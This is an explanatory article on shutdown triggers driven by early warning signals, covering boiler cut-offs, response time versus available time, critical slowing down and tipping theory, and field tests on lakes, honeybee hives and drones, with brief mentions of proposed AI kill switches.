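# Shutdown triggers based on early warning signals, and how they perform under sudden shocks

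## What is an early-warning shutdown trigger, and what makes a shock sudden?

A shutdown trigger is a rule that stops or restricts a system when a stated condition holds. Engineers, regulators or managers write the rule in advance so that nobody has to decide whether to act during an emergency. Boilers, nuclear reactors, railways, power lines and stock exchanges all have them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that such systems are standard equipment in refineries and chemical plants, and that policymakers have recently proposed an equivalent for artificial intelligence.

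Many shutdown triggers depend on early warning signals, which are measurable changes that tend to come before a harmful event and leave time to act. For example, a bearing runs hot before it seizes, so a temperature sensor can stop the machine first. This works well when trouble builds gradually, but if the danger arrives in one jump, the trigger may act too late or not at all. The outcome depends largely on how fast the trigger acts compared with how fast the danger develops.

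### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger involves a hazard, a measured signal, a decision rule, an actuator and a safe state. The low-water cut-off on a steam boiler is a simple example. The hazard is a burner heating metal that has no water behind it, which can collapse the furnace or burst the shell. The signal is the height of the water, and the decision rule is to stop the burner when the water falls below a fixed line. The actuator, the part that does the physical work, is a switch in the burner's circuit. The safe state is a burner that stays off until someone has checked the boiler.

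Oldfield (1999), in *Low Water Cut-Off Technology*, describes two common designs. In one, a float sits in a chamber beside the boiler and moves with the water level. If the float sinks too far, a mechanical linkage opens the switch and the burner goes out. In the other, the water completes an electrical circuit at the tip of an electrode. When the tip is dry, the circuit breaks and the burner stops.

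The float can fail in two ways. A waterlogged float sinks even when the boiler is full and stops the burner unnecessarily. This is a false trip. If the float catches on limescale, it stays up while the water falls, and the burner keeps firing. This missed trip is far more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. False trips can also lead to missed ones. Oldfield warns that operators sometimes bypass the switch on a waterlogged float, which leaves the boiler with no low-water protection.

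The cut-off's reliability also depends on its wiring. If the burner needs an unbroken circuit to run, a cut wire shuts it down, which engineers would call a default-off design. But a cut wire disables the cut-off if it has to complete a circuit to stop the burner.

The safe state usually includes some obstacle to restarting. Virginia's Administrative Code, in the section *Automatic low-water fuel cutoff and/or water-feeding device*, requires two cut-offs on most unattended steam boilers, and the lower one must lock the boiler out. The guide *Boiler Safety Controls* explains the reasoning for a hot-water boiler with an ordinary control set at 180°F and a limit control set at 210°F. If the water reaches 210°F, the ordinary control has almost certainly failed, and a manual reset button brings someone into the boiler room to find out why.

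### Response time and available time

A trigger whose five parts all work can still be useless if its response time is longer than the available time. Available time is the time from the start of a dangerous change to the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. Process engineers call this process safety time. Response time is the time needed to measure, decide, act and bring the system to a safe state.

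Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, works this out for the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, and splits the response into five steps. The basic condition is then:

time to detect + decide + send the signal + move the actuator + settle < available time

Shutdown time includes the time a machine takes to stop after a hazard is detected, which people tend to forget. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a demonstration cell where a light curtain detects an intrusion in 11 milliseconds, but the whole response takes about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. Most of that time is the robot physically coming to a halt, so a sensor twice as fast would barely shorten the response.

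Boiler makers calculate a "sinking time", which is how long the water takes to fall from the cut-off level to the highest heated surface. It is generally five or seven minutes, depending on the fuel. The water between those two levels is the safety buffer, the distance between the point where the trigger acts and the point where harm becomes possible. According to the Combustion Engineering Association's guidance note *Can you get to the boiler in time* (2021), the interval is there so that a competent operator can reach the boiler, or someone further away can hit the emergency stop.

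Sinking time starts at the cut-off level, whereas available time as defined above starts at the original fault. The standard definition of available time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* reproduces from an international safety standard, also starts at the fault. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it when the signal crosses the set point, because the moment of the original fault may be impossible to determine. Either starting point works, provided response time is measured from the same point. If both are measured from the fault, detection time includes the wait for the signal to reach the set point. Anyone who leaves that wait out of the response time but keeps it in the available time will think the trigger is safer than it is.

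A compressor in a chemical plant shows the arithmetic. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give its real settings: the gas normally leaves at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. Their estimate of the time left after the alarm is the remaining distance divided by the rate of change:

time left = (120 − 80) ÷ degrees per minute

They also cite industry guidance that an operator needs about 20 to 30 minutes to detect and understand a safety alarm, decide what to do, and act. A reasonable figure for an automatic trip is 15 to 60 seconds, which PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) uses for a trip at another plant. The heating rates below are invented for illustration.

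| Rate of heating | Time from 80°C to 120°C | Operator (20–30 minutes) | Automatic trip (15–60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C per minute | 40 minutes | in time | in time |
| 4°C per minute | 10 minutes | too late | in time |
| 40°C per minute | 1 minute | too late | in time unless it needs the full minute |
| 400°C per minute | 6 seconds | too late | too late |

A straight line is only a first estimate, since real temperatures and pressures rarely climb at a steady rate. Akintoye and Harrow therefore checked their figures by simulating faults in the plant, including a closed refrigerant valve that overheats this compressor. In all the cases they report, the time left was well below 20 minutes. They concluded that an alarm that relies on an operator to respond could not count as a layer of protection there.

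A shutdown system that meets the condition when installed may later fail it, because its response slows as valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden discusses a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the available time. He calculates that this margin allows response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. He finds that rate disconcertingly high for most equipment, and would rather set the margin according to how badly the particular device is likely to foul.

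### Sudden for whom?

A shock is sudden if it runs its course faster than the trigger can respond. The threshold rate is the safety buffer divided by the response time. With a buffer of 40°C, heating is sudden above 2°C per minute for an operator who needs 20 minutes to respond, and above 160°C per minute for an automatic trip that takes 15 seconds. Heating at 4°C per minute is therefore sudden for the operator but gradual for the trip, although the gas behaves the same way in both cases.

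The same reasoning applies to institutions. If a committee meets once a month, it won't discuss a problem that appears the day after a meeting until about four weeks later. If that problem goes from first sign to disaster in three weeks, it is a sudden shock for the committee, even though a relay that acts in milliseconds would have had ample time to respond. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between human overseers and AI systems that act at superhuman speed.

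At the collider, the proton beam completes a lap in about 89 microseconds. Sakharov notes that some failures become dangerous within one or a few laps, while others take seconds or much longer. Supervisory software can manage the slow failures, but the fast ones need dedicated hardware. The very fastest become dangerous too quickly for any trigger to detect them and respond, so CERN relies on absorbers and collimators, which are blocks of material already placed where a stray beam would hit.

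### Four ways to fail

When a shutdown trigger fails to prevent harm, it is usually for one of four reasons: there was no warning signal, the signal came too late, the alarm was not connected to a shutdown, or the shutdown was too slow. Each problem needs a different fix.

No signal means that the instrument never registered the danger, as with the float caught on limescale. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor on a storage tank failed and the operators got no high-level alarm. An independent switch that should have shut off the inflow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. A signal can also be missing when instruments work, because some hazards produce nothing to measure beforehand. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they lose stability, an effect known as critical slowing down, but many dangerous changes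 happen without this warning.

A late signal is a correct reading that leaves too little time to act. The set point may be too close to the limit, or the sensor may have become slow to respond. CEA describes a weekly boiler test for this, in which the operator lets the water level drop. The boiler fails the test if the water disappears from the gauge glass before the alarm sounds.

An alarm alone warns people of danger but leaves the machine running. Sakharov distinguishes an alarm, which conveys information, from an interlock, which changes what the machine can do next. CEA asks boiler owners whether they know if the heat is off when the low-water alarm sounds. If it is still on, safety depends on a trained person being close enough to act, and CEA wants an emergency stop on completely separate wiring for that case.

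People near a hazard may not trigger a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a February 2026 accident in which a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The hazard was visible and the button was within reach, but stopping the escalator depended on a bystander taking the initiative.

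In a slow stop, the signal is timely and the command goes out, but the system takes too long to become safe, a delay that better sensors would not shorten. Solid-fuel boilers are prone to this. Cutting the fuel to a gas or oil boiler normally cuts the heat, but coal already on the grate keeps burning after the supply stops. The *Property Risk Consulting Guidelines* from AXA XL, a commercial insurer, therefore advise that the cut-off should also close the air dampers.

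A single accident can involve more than one of these. A late signal leaves less time for the stop, so a stop designed to be fast enough can finish too late.

### Forecasting and reacting

Triggers also differ in what they respond to. A reacting trigger acts when a quantity reaches a set level or an event occurs, while a forecasting trigger uses a trend or a model to act on where things appear to be heading. The boiler cut-off acts before any damage, but it is still a reacting trigger because it responds to the current water level and does not estimate future levels.

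California's electricity companies use both kinds of shutdown against wildfire. *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, from the state's utility regulator, CPUC, describes "fast trip" settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second when, for example, a branch hits a line. Companies can't warn customers of these outages. They also switch lines off based on weather forecasts, which leaves time for notice. PG&E (2025) reported to the regulator that its meteorologists saw potential fire weather in their models on 17 January 2025, and that it activated its emergency centre for a planned shutoff the same day. San Diego's utility combines the two approaches by switching on its most sensitive fast-trip settings when forecasts show extreme fire weather.

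Forecasting is attractive because it can allow time for an orderly stop, and in some systems an abrupt one is itself a hazard. Perez contrasts an escalator, where pressing the stop button is generally safe, with a process plant, where a sudden stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

Nuclear plants in the path of a hurricane have a similar reason to start early. *When the Hurricanes Came, Nuclear Plants and Operators Were Ready*, from the American nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, says plants must shut down at least two hours before winds of 73 miles per hour or more reach the site. The Conversation's *Nuclear reactors in hurricanes* reports that the Turkey Point plant in Florida began shutting down 12 hours before Hurricane Andrew arrived in 1992. The storm cut off outside power for five days, and backup generators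 had to keep the reactor cores cool. Because the shutdown had started early, there was less heat to remove when the power went out.

Forecasts can change after they have prompted a shutdown. As Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, the owner of Turkey Point shut down one of the plant's two reactors on 9 September. The storm's path then shifted, so that shutdown may not have been necessary, and the company left the other reactor running because it no longer expected hurricane-force winds at the site. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear units weather Hurricane Irma* reports that the second reactor shut down automatically the next evening because of a valve problem, which a hurricane forecast doesn't cover.

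A forecast can give earlier warning of the compressor overheating, but only once the heating has begun. Suppose the gas starts heating at 4°C per minute from its normal 62°C. After two minutes it is at 70°C, and a trigger that extrapolates this trend can predict that it will reach 120°C in another twelve and a half minutes. The trigger could begin an orderly stop at once, two and a half minutes before the ordinary alarm would sound at 80°C. But in Akintoye and Harrow's simulation, the heating began when a valve closed. Until then the temperature was steady, so the trigger would have predicted 62°C indefinitely.

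## Which sudden changes come with no warning?

A system's small fluctuations can show critical slowing down, an early warning of collapse, while its average readings still look normal. Whether they do depends on what causes the collapse, and several common causes give no sign beforehand.

### Critical slowing down

If someone taps a ball at random at the bottom of a steep bowl, the ball rolls back quickly after each tap. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further, and once the bowl is flat, nothing brings the ball back. Ritchie and Sieber (2015) use a similar picture of a particle in a softening well in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*.

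The simplest mathematical version is:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the resting point, λ is the rate at which the system returns to it, and σ dW is random noise of strength σ. After a disturbance, the distance shrinks to about 37% of its original size in a time of 1/λ. If λ and σ stay constant for long enough, two measurable quantities settle at fixed values:

variance = σ²/(2λ)

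correlation between successive samples = exp(−λΔt)

Δt is the time between samples. The correlation, usually called autocorrelation, measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it.

Suppose an instrument takes a reading once per unit of time (Δt = 1) while λ falls slowly from 1 to 0.1. The recovery time grows from 1 to 10, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. The average of x stays at zero, so a trigger that responds only to the average would not fire.

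The same formulas show what happens to the two indicators when something other than a falling λ is behind the danger.

| What changes | Variance | Autocorrelation (Δt = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| λ falls from 1 to 0.1 | 10 times larger | rises from 0.37 to 0.90 |
| λ rises from 1 to 2 | halves | falls from 0.37 to 0.14 |
| σ doubles | 4 times larger | no change |
| neither λ nor σ | no change | no change |

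A forecasting trigger has to estimate when a system will reach a stability limit, as well as whether it is moving towards one. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, estimate λ from the autocorrelation, fit a straight line to λ² and extend it to zero. They use a straight line because λ² falls linearly when conditions drift steadily towards the most commonly studied kind of stability limit. For example, if λ falls from 1 to 0.8 in ten weeks, λ² falls from 1 to 0.64, and at that pace it reaches zero about 18 weeks later.

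In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) write that calculating these signals ideally takes 50 or more samples for each set of conditions, and that conditions may drift during collection. Early warning signals therefore work best when the danger builds more slowly than the system recovers.

### Drift past a stability limit

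In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues sort abrupt changes by cause: a slow drift past a stability limit, a jump caused by noise, or a change too fast for the system to follow. They produce all three in one simple model of a planet's average temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight. For the slow drift, they dim the sunlight by 0.04% a year until the warm state ceases to exist. For the noise-driven jump, they keep the sunlight constant and add random fluctuations. For the fast change, they move the planet between two sets of conditions that both allow a stable warm state. The temperature recovers if the move's rate parameter is 0.18 per year, but not if it is 0.19.

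Critical slowing down occurs when a system drifts slowly towards its limit and λ shrinks towards zero. Even then, the warning signal can be missing. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual indicators can fail to give warning in fairly simple ecological models, depending on the direction in which disturbances push the system. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe one of these models, with juveniles, adults and their predators. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse only in the juvenile numbers, and only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone. The signal disappeared when the same noise acted on all three groups.

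A system can also look settled without being in a stable state. In *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015) studied systems that linger near a saddle, a balance point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. The system moves so slowly there that an observer may think the state is stable. It then leaves without crossing a stability limit, and Kuehn and colleagues had to develop a separate warning sign for this kind of change.

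A trigger that relied on these indicators could also cause a shutdown when no sudden change is coming. Boettiger and colleagues review a model of grazed prey in which both indicators rise even though the population declines smoothly and never collapses.

### Jumps caused by noise

A system can leave a stable state purely by chance, when an unlikely run of pushes in one direction drives it out. This can happen without any change in λ or σ, so the variance and autocorrelation stay at their usual values until the system is driven out.

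In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) describe the timing with a result from large deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events. The wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), but the duration of the final trip from the resting point to L grows only as log(L/σ). If the edge moves from 2σ away to 4σ away, and the other constants are set to 1, the wait becomes about 160,000 times longer, while the final trip takes only twice as long. A well-protected system of this kind may therefore stay quiet for a very long time and then change almost as quickly as a poorly protected one.

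Boettiger and Hastings had earlier selected simulated systems that jumped by chance, and found that the indicators tended to rise just before the jump. The ecologist John Drake suggested using this pattern for forecasting. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings simulated thousands of records from the linear model above, which has only one resting point, so it cannot jump to another. Records that happened to contain a large excursion showed the same rise. The rise is part of the excursion itself, so it begins only once the excursion is under way, and it also appears when no jump follows.

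This seems to me to settle the matter for forecasting, but it leaves some room for reacting triggers.

By their account, an excursion that is fast for the system may still be slow for the people managing it. For example, a chance decline that is quick for a forest could leave years to respond.

The odds of a chance jump can also rise while the indicators appear to improve. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) consider a bowl that narrows without getting shallower. The edge comes closer, but the sides become steeper, so λ rises and both indicators fall. Halving the width has the same effect on escape times as running the process four times faster. They simulated a population losing territory to a competitor, and the variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half as the danger grew, so anyone watching for critical slowing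 down would have concluded that the population was becoming more stable. None of the 5,000 simulated populations lasted beyond 871 units of time.

If the noise grows, the variance rises but the autocorrelation does not. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, found this combination before major crashes in American and European stock markets, and inferred that growing fluctuations had probably caused the crashes. However, rising variance indicates the timing of a crash only roughly. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. Nine preceded a financial crisis by three months to five years, and the other seven were false alarms.

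### Changes too fast to follow

In a fast-drift collapse, a stable state exists at every moment but moves too quickly for the system to keep up, like a bowl slid sideways without changing its shape. In the linear model of Ashwin and colleagues, when the stable state moves at a steady speed r, the system trails it by r/λ and tips if this lag exceeds the distance to the edge. With a recovery rate λ of 1 per day and an edge 5 units away, the system can follow a stable state that moves 4 units a day, but not one that moves 6.

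Since λ is constant in this model, neither indicator changes. Ashwin and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to expect the usual methods to predict such collapses in general, except in some cases of steady drift, where the problem becomes an ordinary stability limit in a frame of reference that moves with the resting point.

The exception arises because most real bowls flatten towards the rim. A system that lags behind sits higher up the side, where the pull back is weaker, so it recovers more slowly even though the bowl has kept its shape. In the simplest curved model, the return rate is 2√(1 − r), where r is the speed of the resting point as a fraction of the critical speed. The rate is 2 when the resting point is still, 1 at 75% of the critical speed and 0.2 at 99%. The indicators have time to rise if the speed builds up gradually, but if it jumps straight past the critical value,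 the system never settles at those low return rates.

Ritchie and Sieber tested a case in between. They moved the resting point along a smooth ramp whose speed peaked just below the critical value, and added weak noise. If the resting point had stayed still, noise this weak would have taken around 10⁷³ time units to dislodge the system. During the ramp, about 36% of the simulated systems escaped. At peak speed, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise and the variance had barely moved, but both had risen by the time escapes were most common, about 1.5 time units later.

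So fast drift can give some warning, but the warning might be hard to use in a trigger. The 1.5 time units are only about three times the system's normal recovery time after a disturbance. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution, which is like observing an enormous number of identical systems at once. A trigger usually relies on data from a single system, which gives very few independent readings in three recovery times.

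Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) points out that the standard formulas assume constant conditions and a linear response, and that both assumptions cause errors when conditions drift. Their *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (2016) derives an approximation for the chance that noise tips a system when conditions change more slowly than the critical speed, which helps to estimate how often the indicators will mislead. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports that both indicators rose before a fast-drift collapse in a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation. That result depends on when the collapse is considered to have started, and the paper describes the general case as still unclear.

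### Shocks from outside

The closed valve that overheated the compressor is an example of an outside step shock, in which an event outside the system changes its conditions all at once or pushes it straight past a critical threshold. λ and σ are normal until the shock, and no analysis of past readings can reveal it because its cause lies outside the system. Boettiger and colleagues list collapses caused by large outside forcing among those that critical slowing down does not precede. In two economic models, Guttal and colleagues found that large random shocks typically caused a crash without any early warning signal.

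The indicators may still help show how large a shock the system could survive. As conditions deteriorate, the system moves closer to its threshold, and a smaller shock can push it past. High variance and autocorrelation could therefore be a reason to reduce exposure, even though they don't indicate when a shock will arrive. Low values are less useful, because a large enough shock can tip a system that recovers well from small ones.

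### How speed eats into the warning

Even when critical slowing down occurs, a faster drift leaves less time to act on it. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured this in a heated tube at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Air flowed through a horizontal duct one metre long, past an electrically heated wire mesh. Above a certain heating power, sound waves and heat reinforce each other, and the quiet tube develops violent, regular pressure oscillations. The same instability can destroy rocket engines and damage gas turbines.

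Pavithran and Sujith first raised the power in steps, letting the tube settle each time, and found that the oscillations began at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage continuously, at a different constant rate in each run, while a sensor recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second. They calculated several candidate signals from a moving one-second window and defined the onset as the moment when the oscillations grew fastest.

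The two signals that gave useful warning were the autocorrelation, with an alarm set at 0.4, and the Hurst exponent, with an alarm set at 0.1. The Hurst exponent measures how fluctuations scale with the length of the record, and it falls towards zero as irregular noise gives way to a regular oscillation. The variance rose steeply only at about the onset, although under the textbook formula it should rise along with the autocorrelation. Earlier studies had found variance to be a better indicator than autocorrelation, so an indicator that works well for one system may be a poor choice for another.

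The lead time, from alarm to onset, shrank as the voltage rose faster. If r is the rate of increase:

lead time from autocorrelation ∝ r^(−0.76)

lead time from the Hurst exponent ∝ r^(−0.84)

An increase ten times as fast therefore leaves about 17% of the lead time with autocorrelation and 14% with the Hurst exponent. An increase a hundred times as fast leaves about 3% and 2%. The scaling exponents behind these percentages are uncertain by about ±0.1, and they barely changed when Pavithran and Sujith moved the alarm thresholds. The signals also stayed flat when the power was constant and well below the limit, so the alarms were not going off at random.

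If the alarm had always come at the same number of volts before the onset, raising the voltage ten times faster would have cut the lead time to 10%. The actual lead time was a little longer than that because the oscillations started at higher power on faster runs. At 120 millivolts per second, the onset came about 470 watts past the 600-watt limit. On a fast run, the alarm therefore came at a power far below that of the onset, but only a short time before it.

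The lead time must be longer than the trigger's response time. Suppose a slow drift gives ten seconds of warning and the trigger needs two seconds to make the system safe. With the exponent for autocorrelation, the warning becomes too short once the drift is a little over eight times faster. The signal would still be correct, but the shutdown would finish after the onset.

These figures come from one laboratory device with a smooth air flow, chosen because its transition is repeatable. In Pavithran and Sujith's mathematical model of a similar transition, the lead time again fell as a power of the rate, but with different exponents. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to hold in other systems than the 17% figure.

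### When one collapse sets off another

A slow drift can turn into a fast one. Ashwin and colleagues (2025) study pairs of systems in which a slow upstream system influences a faster downstream one. Outside conditions change very slowly and push the upstream system towards its limit. When the upstream system collapses, conditions for the downstream system start to change rapidly, and it may collapse before the upstream collapse has finished.

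Warnings for the downstream system then last about as long as the upstream collapse, however slowly conditions deteriorated beforehand. If conditions deteriorate over fifty years but the upstream collapse takes one year, the downstream system gives at most about a year's warning. Its stability may hardly change before the upstream collapse begins.

Ashwin and colleagues tested this in simulations by extrapolating λ² to predict whether a collapse would happen within a set time. They scored how well the predictions distinguished runs that collapsed from runs that did not. When the upstream system influenced the downstream one continuously, predictions for the downstream system had some skill, though less than those for the upstream system. When the influence changed only during the upstream collapse, predictions made before that collapse were no better than chance.

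Even for a single system, the method's skill dropped quickly as the prediction reached further ahead. The method also failed when conditions approached the limit and then turned back. The line through λ² still predicted a collapse that never came, because extending the line assumes that the past trend will continue.

Ashwin and colleagues suggest melting ice in Greenland as a possible real case. The ice sheet changes slowly, but its meltwater could disrupt the Atlantic's overturning circulation, and the flow of fresh water would be greatest while the ice was collapsing. Someone who monitored only the ocean might get little warning. Monitoring the ice as well could give more, since it is the ice sheet that the slow drift gradually destabilises.

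## How well do early warning signals predict in real data?

In the most careful field tests, early warning signals have predicted collapse poorly, often no better than chance. They have done better on drones, whose sensors take hundreds of readings a second and whose loss of control can build up as the theory describes. Much of the earlier support came from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed, which makes a signal look more predictive than it is.

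### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Suppose ten lakes out of 1,000 collapse, and autocorrelation rises in eight of those ten and in a tenth of the 990 healthy lakes. Only 8 of the 107 alarms are then correct, and the other 99 are false. A researcher who studied only the collapsed lakes might conclude that the signal is 80% reliable, because they would not see the false alarms.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake made in a California criminal case. The prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. But a person who matches may still be quite likely to be innocent, even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

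Chance collapses add a second bias. In simulations, Boettiger and Hastings found that the indicators tend to rise just before such collapses even when conditions have not deteriorated. An archive of past collapses may well include some of these, and anyone who tests an indicator on it will count those rises as successful warnings.

Experiments with replicates avoid both problems. Field studies can at least deal with the first by including systems that stayed healthy. Those comparisons help reveal false alarms. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo a critical transition (an abrupt shift past a stability limit).

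### Nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included lakes that had stayed stable. They first identified critical transitions in long plankton records from nine lakes, among them Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. A change counted only if plankton numbers jumped suddenly over time, also jumped when plotted against water temperature and nutrients, and fell into two separate clusters. The records also had to suggest that the change was hard to reverse.

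Only four of the 18 plankton communities met these criteria. Each was either the plant plankton or the animal plankton of a different lake. This gave 44 time series that underwent a critical transition and 242 that did not. O'Brien and colleagues removed the data recorded after each transition and checked how often each method classified a series correctly.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
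|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 59% | 71% |
| One series at a time, expanding window | 57% | 67% |
| Several series combined, rolling window | no clear difference from 50% | no clear difference from 50% |
| One series at a time, rolling window | no clear difference from 50% | 29% |
| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | about 41% | about 41% |

A rolling-window method calculates the indicator over a fixed-length stretch that moves along the record. An expanding-window method adds each new reading to all the earlier ones and gives a warning when the indicator crosses a threshold.

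Even the 71% is uncertain, with a plausible range of 47% to 87%. It is also a best case, because for each method O'Brien and colleagues chose the way of removing trends and seasonal cycles that worked best on the lakes that underwent a transition. A lake manager has to choose without knowing the outcome.

EWSNet's overall score does not show how severely it trades false alarms against missed transitions. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the other series as stable. At those rates, the full set of 286 series would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so about 17% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would add almost no information, since 15% of all the series were heading for a transition. A second version, trained on rescaled data, correctly identified 77% of the stable series but detected only 12% of the transitions.

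The scores may even overstate how well the signals would work as a shutdown trigger. Some lakes changed abruptly without meeting the criteria for a critical transition, and the scoring counted the absence of a warning before those changes as correct. An operator who wanted to prevent any abrupt change would count it as a missed shutdown.

### Honeybee colonies

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, ask separately whether a system can produce the signal, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it predicts collapse. Honeybee colonies can produce the signal, but it was hard to measure and predicted collapse poorly.

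For the first test, Proverbio and colleagues analysed three models of a bee colony. In all three, the colony shrinks as the death rate of foraging bees rises, and it reaches zero at a critical rate. Critical slowing down occurs before that point, so variance and autocorrelation should rise.

They then simulated one of the models to see how much data a beekeeper would need. With 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years, the rise became statistically significant after about 1,600 days if readings were taken more than once every 100 days. With one year of data, no lasting signal appeared, even with ten readings a day. Parasitic mites and the virus associated with them can destroy a colony within one or two years, so the colony would usually die before the warning came.

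The third test used hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were heavily infested with mites and collapsed, while five treated hives survived. Every 20 minutes, sensors recorded the temperature inside the hives. Proverbio and colleagues scored how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
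|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts, but similar trends appeared in healthy hives. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, which does not depend on that theory.

Even that would have made a poor trigger. Proverbio and colleagues looked for the alarm level that best separated infested from healthy hives on average temperature. With daily data, the alarm went off in three of the five infested hives and all five healthy ones. With 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten. They chose the level after the outcomes were known, so it would probably do worse on new hives.

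The study covered only ten hives in one season, and temperature is an imprecise guide to a colony's strength, since in some hives it held steady while the colony shrank. Some alarms came weeks before the main change in the temperature pattern, but the exact dates of collapse are unknown, so the study can't establish a reliable lead time. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still help beekeepers. That seems reasonable if the response is to inspect or treat the hive, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

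### Drones and a simulated pendulum

The best evidence for early warning signals comes from machines. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) damaged one propeller at a time on a four-rotor drone, by 10% or 15%. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% during demanding manoeuvres. The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, none of which ended in a crash. They calculated the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds over windows of 0.6 seconds.

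With 10% damage the drone still flew almost normally, but its autocorrelation had already risen. A rotor's median autocorrelation was higher than that of a rotor on an undamaged drone 59% of the time, and 76% of the time with 15% damage. The difference is clear across hundreds of flights, but 59% is too close to chance to justify grounding a drone after one flight. Wind also raised the autocorrelation, which made moderate damage hard to recognise.

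The damage was set before each flight, so the experiment didn't measure lead time. It showed that the indicator can reveal a loss of stability relative to a drone's normal behaviour. Van Beers and colleagues point out that the indicator doesn't show how far a drone is from the critical threshold, and that a drone that starts close to it may lose control before the indicator changes meaningfully.

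Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, found the same pattern in simulations of a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart. They increased the force tipping the pole in steps and ran 100 simulations at each step. At three times the normal force, the pole fell in 98% of runs. The median autocorrelation had already risen at lower forces, from 0.74 at normal force to 0.79 at double and 0.83 at two and a half times. At double force, the average error in the pole's angle was still slightly smaller than at half force, so a trigger based on the angle alone would have had no increase to detect.

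*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) measured lead times. Most of the data came from two drones that pilots had deliberately spun very fast. Delays in the motors made the drones wobble more and more until they tipped past 90 degrees, which counted as loss of control. The study's forecaster runs three detectors on the rotor speeds, covering roughly the last 0.4, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As control deteriorates, the detector with the shortest window should respond first, and the forecaster estimates the time left from the spacing between detections.

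Across four drones, the method detected 90 of 91 losses of control. In the remaining flight, it raised the alarm before the spin began. It also raised false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights, although one was during rotor oscillations of a kind that often ended in loss of control. The forecasts gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, with an average of about 0.44 seconds on the smallest drone.

That is too short for most pilots but long for that drone's controller, which updates 4,000 times a second. Van Beers and colleagues consider it enough to prevent the loss of control, but they have not yet tested this by connecting the forecaster to a controller. They also exclude collisions and sudden catastrophic faults, because these happen without a gradual approach to detect.

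### From indicator to trigger

A shutdown trigger needs its threshold, window length and method for removing trends fixed in advance, whereas a researcher can adjust an indicator after seeing the whole record. The drone forecaster came closest to meeting this requirement. Van Beers and colleagues took settings from one of the spinning drones and applied them to two others that sometimes shot upwards out of control. The forecaster caught all eight of these events, although one drone needed different averaging windows and both needed their own normal flights as a baseline. Its estimates of the time left before an event were less reliable, with average errors of about 3.1 seconds on one drone and 0.7 seconds on the other.

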